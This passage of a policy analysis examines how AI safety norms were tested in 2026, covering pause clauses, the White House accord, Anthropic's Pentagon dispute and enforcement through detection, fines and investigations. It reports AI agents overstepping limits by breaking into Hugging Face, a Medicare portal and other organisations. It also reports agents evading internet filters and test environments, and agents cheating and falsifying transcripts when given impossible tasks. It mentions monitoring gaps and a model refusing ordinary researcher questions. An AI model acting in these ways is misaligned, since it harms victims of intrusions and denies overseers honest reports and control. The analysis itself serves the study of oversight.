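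Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company would help nobody by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will soon build equally capable models, and the careful developer will have less influence over how the industry handles them. The short lag between leading models and their imitators supports this argument.

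However, a clause based on a company's lead can bind very few companies for very little time. Let L be the lead in months and S the smallest lead that the company considers significant. If the company stops while its nearest rival keeps closing the gap by one month every month, the longest pause the clause can require is:

longest pause = L − S

A company that leads by six months and considers a four-month lead significant could resume after a two-month pause. In a close race, where nobody leads by four months, the clause binds no one, even though that is when companies have the strongest motive to cut corners.

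Chris Painter of METR also warned that without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger can grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. The policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competition. Anthropic could argue that it may define its thresholds relative to what other companies' models already do, but then the most reckless company would help set everyone's limit.

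Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

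These conditions make OpenAI's clause easier to check than Anthropic's, because outsiders can see a competitor's release but not a lead in unreleased models. Both clauses, however, allow one company's carelessness to weaken another's promise. A reciprocal clause, in which a company promises to pause if named competitors pause under the same terms, would do more for restraint because it would give those competitors a reason to accept. Neither a lead clause nor OpenAI's adjustment clause gives them one.

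### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* and in announcements at the time, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted the pause | Promised in advance? |
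|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security | Until the work met the requirements | Possible Critical cyber capability | Partly. Its framework required a halt at the Critical level |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | No specific promise |
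| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A need for more evidence of alignment | No specific promise |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins by its models during tests | No specific promise |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No end date given | Agents that got around restrictions | No specific promise |

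News reports differed on why OpenAI paused training in September. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that evaded internet filtering during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Most of these pauses followed something that had already gone wrong. Only the first was close to what a published threshold required, and OpenAI acted then on doubt rather than a confirmed result. This suggests that companies currently respond more to incidents than to test scores. The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI stopped valuable work several times while its competitors continued.

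The companies may have paused because running the models had become a legal and commercial danger to them, which would explain why the pauses were short and limited. Nobody outside the companies could confirm what had stopped or when it restarted.

Pausing without a promise also does little to help companies coordinate, because a competitor deciding whether to hold back needs to know beforehand what others will do. If OpenAI had published what kind of incident would make it stop, Anthropic could have adopted the same trigger, and both could have asked an outsider to check.

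### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

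An embedded evaluator could solve some of the problems that weaken evaluations and pauses. Standard pre-deployment testing doesn't include access to a developer's internal systems. With that access, an embedded evaluator could see whether the developer had trained a model to hide its reasoning, or whether a paused run had really stopped.

The clearest sign that either company has acted on the pledge is the assessment of covert behaviour that Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November. This is a real step, but it covers only one kind of risk, and according to thezvi's headline, OpenAI only "somewhat" embedded its evaluators. To judge whether either company has fully kept its word, outsiders would need to know what the evaluators may inspect, whether anyone must act on a bad finding, and whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval, because evaluators who must stay silent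 give the public no more proof than employees do, however much they see.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

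The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text, which can be compared with the five parts of a usable norm.

| Part | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The six companies that signed |
| What triggers it | Training or deploying a frontier model, with no capability threshold |
| What it forbids | No release or training run outright. Companies must ensure that models do not hack systems "in unintended ways" |
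| What proves compliance | Checks by an internal team and an independent outsider, with reports to a board committee |
| What follows a breach | The company fixes the problem. The accord sets no penalty |

The accord is stronger on proof than most of the national rules that Schwab and colleagues studied, because it gives an outsider a defined role. It also covers training, so it would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

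The accord's weakness is that auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore approve a lax limit if the developer's software enforces it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could thus choose an evaluator whose methods suit it.

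The accord also never requires a company to stop. It would have allowed the sale of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model's main capability test gave no robust result. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but lawmakers who did so would have to add at least a standard for the controls and a consequence for failing to meet it.

### Anthropic's limits on the military

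Amodei signed the accord four days after his company lost an appeal against the same administration. That case concerned a limit on a customer, and it is the hardest test so far of whether a company can keep to a norm that a state opposes.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

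In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake would do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument resembles the norm on evaluation, because the company that had tested the model was refusing to vouch for it in a particular use.

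Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, though no evidence links the two events. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits on the use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic kept these limits despite a customer's threats, but it had given up a promise about its own development, which only critics would punish it for breaking.

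Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It published contract language that allowed all lawful purposes but barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can weaken that protection by revising its policy, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place after such a revision.

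### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with a law for essential suppliers and then treat it as a possible saboteur. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model.

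On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws require different things. The appeals court held that the procurement law before it requires only a reasonable finding of risk. The majority wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the procurement law required malicious intent too.

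The evidence of risk was open to dispute. The appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to the California order, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic had no access to the military's copies of Claude and could enforce its limits only by contract. But the appeals court worried that Anthropic might design future versions to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, which is possible through training.

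On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on only three earlier cases in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

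### Whether a supplier can hold the line

The first argument for the Pentagon is that voters choose the government that commands the armed forces but do not choose Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, a commander cannot plan a mission around software that might refuse an order partway through.

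This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop defence contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order did. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin, too, said the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor.

Anthropic has kept its two limits but has not shown that they stopped anything. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. It is uncertain whether the limits even affected how the military used Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Since Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models, it could not have detected a breach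 of its terms.

A limit that every major supplier shared would be much harder to avoid. The idea had some support among competitors' staff. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But their employers would have had to refuse the same contract, and they could see from Anthropic's punishment what might happen if they did. The controls in the White House accord, which both companies signed, do not mention autonomous weapons or surveillance.

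Anthropic could afford the exclusion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company's own estimate that it lost billions of dollars in business as a result. Yet when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in within days.

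The sale also exposes public shareholders to the cost of the next refusal. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the company filed to go public only weeks after Amodei had argued for slower development. Critics quoted by NPR expect the listing to test whether Anthropic will keep putting safety ahead of commercial success, as McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, and securities law gives it a new reason not to mislead investors about its safeguards. But a pause or a lost contract can now move the share price the same day. On 20 November, the day after the shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

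## Finding violations and making them costly

The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for keeping a limit. For a norm to work, breaking a limit must have worse consequences than keeping it. That takes five steps: detecting the breach, attributing it to whoever is responsible, disclosing it, judging it against a standard and responding. In 2026 AI agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and these intrusions tested all five steps.

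### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

OpenAI had its first chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face about six weeks beforehand. In late May an internal team noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company now believes the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

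The attack began on 11 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken in, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, and it publicly disclosed its role the next day.

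Identifying the attacker therefore depended on its own records and its willingness to call the victim. A developer with worse records might never have linked itself to the attack, and a less honest one could have kept quiet.

### An email to a public inbox

The Australian case took much longer. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day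 and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported it.

The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But Australia had no standard for judging the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they could choose whether to report such breaches and would welcome a law requiring them to.

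On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans a law in 2027 and a regulator that can impose penalties. It will also consider creating a new crime for developers whose models cause harm that reasonable precautions could have prevented, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*.

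### The intrusions compared

Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, though it said they had reached only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

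| Intrusion | Who brought it to light | Time from act to disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the culprit | Training pauses and an outside investigation |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | 83 days to the agency, about 14 weeks to the public | A government review and plans for a law |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Up to four months | Pauses in outside cyber tests and some training |
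| US government websites, summer | OpenAI | Disclosed in late September | A wider pause in training and tool use |

Hugging Face, whose business is running AI models, was the only victim to expose an intrusion before the developer did. The table also omits any incidents that nobody found or chose to disclose. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

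### Deadlines start only when someone notices

Several laws and codes set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. None of the three below clearly covered the Medicare breach, but their deadlines, counted from 12 August, offer a benchmark for OpenAI's reporting speed.

| Standard | Deadline after discovery | Latest date for telling Australia |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
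| EU code of practice, for serious cyber breaches | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 29 days | 10 September |

Any of these deadlines would have brought the news at least two weeks sooner. But OpenAI did not record the breach until 54 days after it happened, and no deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened that delay. Such a deadline could even give a company a reason not to look for breaches. A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to search, such as monitoring every run in which a capable model has access to tools. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack. For the most severe alerts, its staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

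The deadline should also start when anyone in the company sees the warning signs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its role a day after its leaders understood it, which would meet every standard in the table. But the internal team had first noticed something wrong nearly two months before the disclosure.

### Six days on the premises

Somebody then has to decide what a breach means. OpenAI invited two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. The groups' 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

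METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the limits of the investigation. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could remove any non-public information from the text. The scope excluded the earlier warning signs in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

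The two reports agree that tasks the agents could not solve were an important cause of the cheating. METR found that the cheating usually started with agents that had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Outsiders had much less access to information about why OpenAI missed the signs in May, which matters more for deciding whether the company was careless.

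METR also admits to a non-financial conflict of interest. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted compulsory investigations like those the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts into air crashes.

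The comparison is a good one, partly because American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore help find the cause without the report being used against them in those lawsuits. METR has asked for similar access, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

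### What each method can reach

The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Evaluation before deployment | Biological and cyber capabilities | Lethal decisions | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Partly, once something has gone wrong | Partly. Developers can report their own agents more easily than customers' misuse | Rarely | Yes, if victims realise |
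| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes, until the weights are public | Only if the army allows it | Yes, for public chatbots |
| Audits | Yes, by comparing test records with published claims | Yes, for vetting and security | Only by people with clearance | Yes, for companies that keep records |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at great personal risk | Rarely, because fraudsters employ few people who would talk |
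| Monitoring of computing power | Only that a large model exists | Only that a large model exists | No | No |

Outside evaluators test the widest range of a model's capabilities, but they see only the versions a developer offers, on the dates it offers them. They can also cause incidents, as AISI did when its test led agents to invent false identities. Auditors can examine periods without incidents as well as periods with them. An auditor at OpenAI in June could have asked which tests ran without monitoring, and the answer would have exposed the monitoring gap before anyone exploited it.

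Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report those risks. But staff can only report what they recognise. The team that noticed the messages in May had apparently seen something whose meaning was unclear, and had no secret to expose.

Monitoring computing power is possible because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. An outsider could use chip sales, power consumption and satellite images to learn that a large training run was probably under way. This evidence would not show whether the developer had tested the model, or that about 700 agents inside an ordinary data centre were attacking another company. Such monitoring could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but that is not one of the four norms.

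### Why military use is the hardest to check

An army controls nearly all the evidence of how it uses AI. The records of a strike are secret, often for good reason, because an enemy who knew how a targeting system worked could learn to fool it. Survivors can't tell from a crater whether an officer or a program chose the target. Even the supplier may know nothing about how its AI is used, as happened to Anthropic when the military ran Claude on the military's own systems. The few public details about Lavender came from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli army disputes them.

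Older arms control agreements covered things that inspectors could count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite some loss of sovereignty, because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk. Those inspectors can weigh uranium, but human judgement leaves no comparable material to inspect, and an army can change a weapon's mode in software after inspectors leave.

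As a partial remedy, an army could compute a digital fingerprint of its log after each strike and deposit the fingerprint with a neutral body, without revealing the log itself. If a court or an inquiry later obtained the log, it could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would make a false account riskier to write, though it wouldn't prove that the log was complete or that the officer who signed it had thought for more than 20 seconds.

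### How likely detection must be

A simple calculation shows how much detection a norm needs. Suppose two rival developers have agreed to hold back, and either can cheat in any round, where a round might last a year.

- T is a developer's payoff in a round when it cheats.
- R is its payoff in a round when both hold back.
- P is its payoff in a round after restraint has collapsed.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one.
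- q is the chance that the rival learns of cheating in a given round and abandons restraint for good.

Cheating gains T − R immediately. With probability q it also costs R − P in every later round, and those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Holding back is the better choice if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives:

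δq(R − P) ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A rival can respond only after detection, attribution, disclosure and judgement all succeed. If these four steps are independent and each succeeds with probability s, then q = s⁴.

| Weight on the future (δ) | Minimum q | Reliability needed at each of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 71% |
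| 0.6 | 0.67 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% |

A developer that cares a lot about the future will hold back even if its rival would discover only a quarter of its breaches. One that puts a weight of 0.6 on the next round will hold back only if the chance of exposure is at least two-thirds, and if the weight is below 0.5, even certain exposure won't deter it. Doing well at one step can't make up for failing at another. If a company detected every breach but disclosed only a fifth of them, the chance of exposure, q, could be at most 0.2 unless outsiders found some of the rest.

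Nobody knows q for any AI company, but outsiders could estimate part of it. Suppose they searched a random sample of a company's runs and found 20 breaches, 12 of which the company's monitors had already flagged. They would estimate the company's detection rate at about 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 81 percent. If the company disclosed 40 percent of the breaches it detected, q would be about 0.24, just below what a patient developer with δ = 0.8 requires.

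### Where the calculation fails

The payoffs are invented, and the model assumes that they stay the same for an unlimited number of rounds. In AI, the payoffs may change and the race may end soon. If a developer thinks that one successful breach could win the race permanently, T is enormous. If a developer puts a weight of 0.9 on the future but sees a one-in-three chance of no further round, its effective weight is 0.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 11 to 67 percent.

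In the model, the rival also abandons restraint forever, which would hurt the rival too. A more forgiving response, such as retaliating for only two rounds, would need much better detection. At δ = 0.8, the required q would rise from 0.25 to 0.69.

False accusations create the opposite problem. Suppose restraint has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any round even when nobody has cheated. At δ = 0.8, a developer would then hold back only if cheating raised the chance of collapse to at least 35 percent. Even then, restraint between two honest rivals would last only 20 rounds on average, so an impartial judge's ability to clear the innocent is as useful as the ability to convict.

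OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Medicare without any decision by the company, which was saving money by not monitoring them better. A penalty cannot deter the agents, but it can change how much their developer spends on preventing accidents. For the 2026 intrusions, T − R is best understood as the money and time a developer saves by taking weak precautions.

A fine can do some of the work of detection. If a developer pays F whenever its breach comes to light, the condition becomes:

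q(F + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)) ≥ T − R

A fine of 5, equal to the whole payoff from cheating, lowers the required q from 0.67 to 0.25 for the developer with δ = 0.6.

### Fines and lawsuits

The largest fines come from the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. American states set fines in fixed dollar amounts.

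| Source of penalty | Main sanction | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Court or agency orders, with fines for breaking them | Inquiry under way |
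| State consumer-protection lawsuits | Damages, civil penalties and changes to the product | Filed from June 2026 |

If a developer expects a 25 percent chance of a $1 million fine, the fine alone deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times California's maximum fine in its share sale. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, enough to pay for a lot of monitoring.

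But these laws may not cover the 2026 intrusions. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", mostly ones that involve death, injury or catastrophe. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that covers agents that falsified a few transcripts. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That attack also took place three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

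The FTC has no special AI law, but it can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. It took the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in mid-October the agency demanded documents from both companies about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so the main threat is an order that would put the company under FTC supervision for years. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

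Eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The suits mainly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, but the attorneys general also seek a limit on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet established any of these allegations.

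Consumer law can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a company that advertises a safeguard and then neglects it may have deceived its customers. This gives soft law some of the force its critics say it lacks. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, and it barely applies to those that never promised anything.

### Contracts, insurance and chips

Governments could also refuse to buy from any developer that hides an incident, which would require no new legislation. But they can use the same power to punish restraint, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed. Procurement rules support a norm only if they tie the loss of a contract to a published standard that officials can't change after a dispute.

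Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it causes. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, favours this approach and treats AI as a tool whose owner is responsible for it. Damages for the Medicare breach would have been tiny, because the agent apparently took no personal information. If a disaster killed thousands, damages could exceed everything the developer owned, leaving part of them unpaid. Liability therefore works best for harm between these extremes.

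Insurers could charge careless developers more, or refuse cover until an auditor had checked their controls. To set a fair price, they need records of past losses. They have few such records, and some have preferred to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Compulsory incident reports would help insurers as much as they would help regulators.

Access to advanced chips gives states their strongest leverage over one another, since few companies can make them. A government can refuse to export chips to a country whose developers break a norm, but this works poorly as a penalty when the refusal doesn't depend on whether they break it. The United States already restricts China's access for wider strategic reasons, so a Chinese developer that kept every norm would still not get the chips. In the calculation, the restrictions lower R and P by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the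 same.

Chips that a country already has are harder to use as leverage. Under some proposals, the parties to a treaty would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop the others by withholding a key. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes it will not exist. A great power's main reason to comply would then be the damage to its reputation if it broke the agreement. Such damage is a weak sanction against a state that expects a decisive military advantage.

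### Making it cheaper to confess

Heavy penalties can reduce detection by discouraging disclosure. The companies disclosed most of the known intrusions themselves, and each disclosure gave regulators and lawyers more material. According to Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, the FTC's inquiry extends even to METR, one of the outsiders investigating the incidents.

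Suppose a company has found its own breach and believes that outsiders would otherwise discover it with probability p. If it considers only the penalties, it will report when:

penalty after reporting ≤ p × penalty after concealment

If p is 20 percent, the penalty for a company that reports an incident must be no more than a fifth of the penalty for one that hides it. The Medicare breach suggests that p can be low, since Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI nearly three months later. Australia is expected to give some protection to companies that report on time. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then skimp on precautions and report every accident afterward. A penalty that starts low and rises with each similar incident would keep some pressure on developers to prevent them.

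### What researchers think of enforcement

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about red lines for AI that automates AI research, and defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured some form of transparency.

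One objection was that a precise line stops matching the danger it is meant to capture. A ban on exceeding a certain test score is easy to check, but the score may have little to do with whether AI research has escaped human control. Participants also worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. One former company researcher still saw merit in crude rules and compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

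A researcher at a frontier company called verifying compliance "a nightmare". Some participants thought it would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and often said so unprompted. One wanted compulsory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

The study is better evidence of which arguments people make than of how common those arguments are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. The interviews took place before the intrusions of 2026, which might have moved opinion either way. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for outside scrutiny of what companies do internally, but it also confirms how hard that scrutiny is, since OpenAI itself did not understand what its agents were doing.

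A preference for transparency still requires verification, because someone has to check that a company's reports are true and complete. But mistakes are less serious, since misreading a report leads to another question, while misreading a red line can stop a product or start a confrontation between states.

How intrusive enforcement has to be depends on whom the norm binds. Frontier developers are few, and their data centres are too large to hide. Inspectors could examine their test records, monitoring logs and access controls without reading ordinary users' conversations, much as bank supervisors examine banks without monitoring their customers. The fear of surveillance is far more justified for open models, because making sure that nobody runs an unmarked chatbot, or retrains a downloaded model to help with attacks, would mean searching private computers on a scale that few free societies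 would accept. For people who use open models, governments can instead punish fraud and hacking, and companies can screen DNA orders and fix software flaws before anyone attacks.
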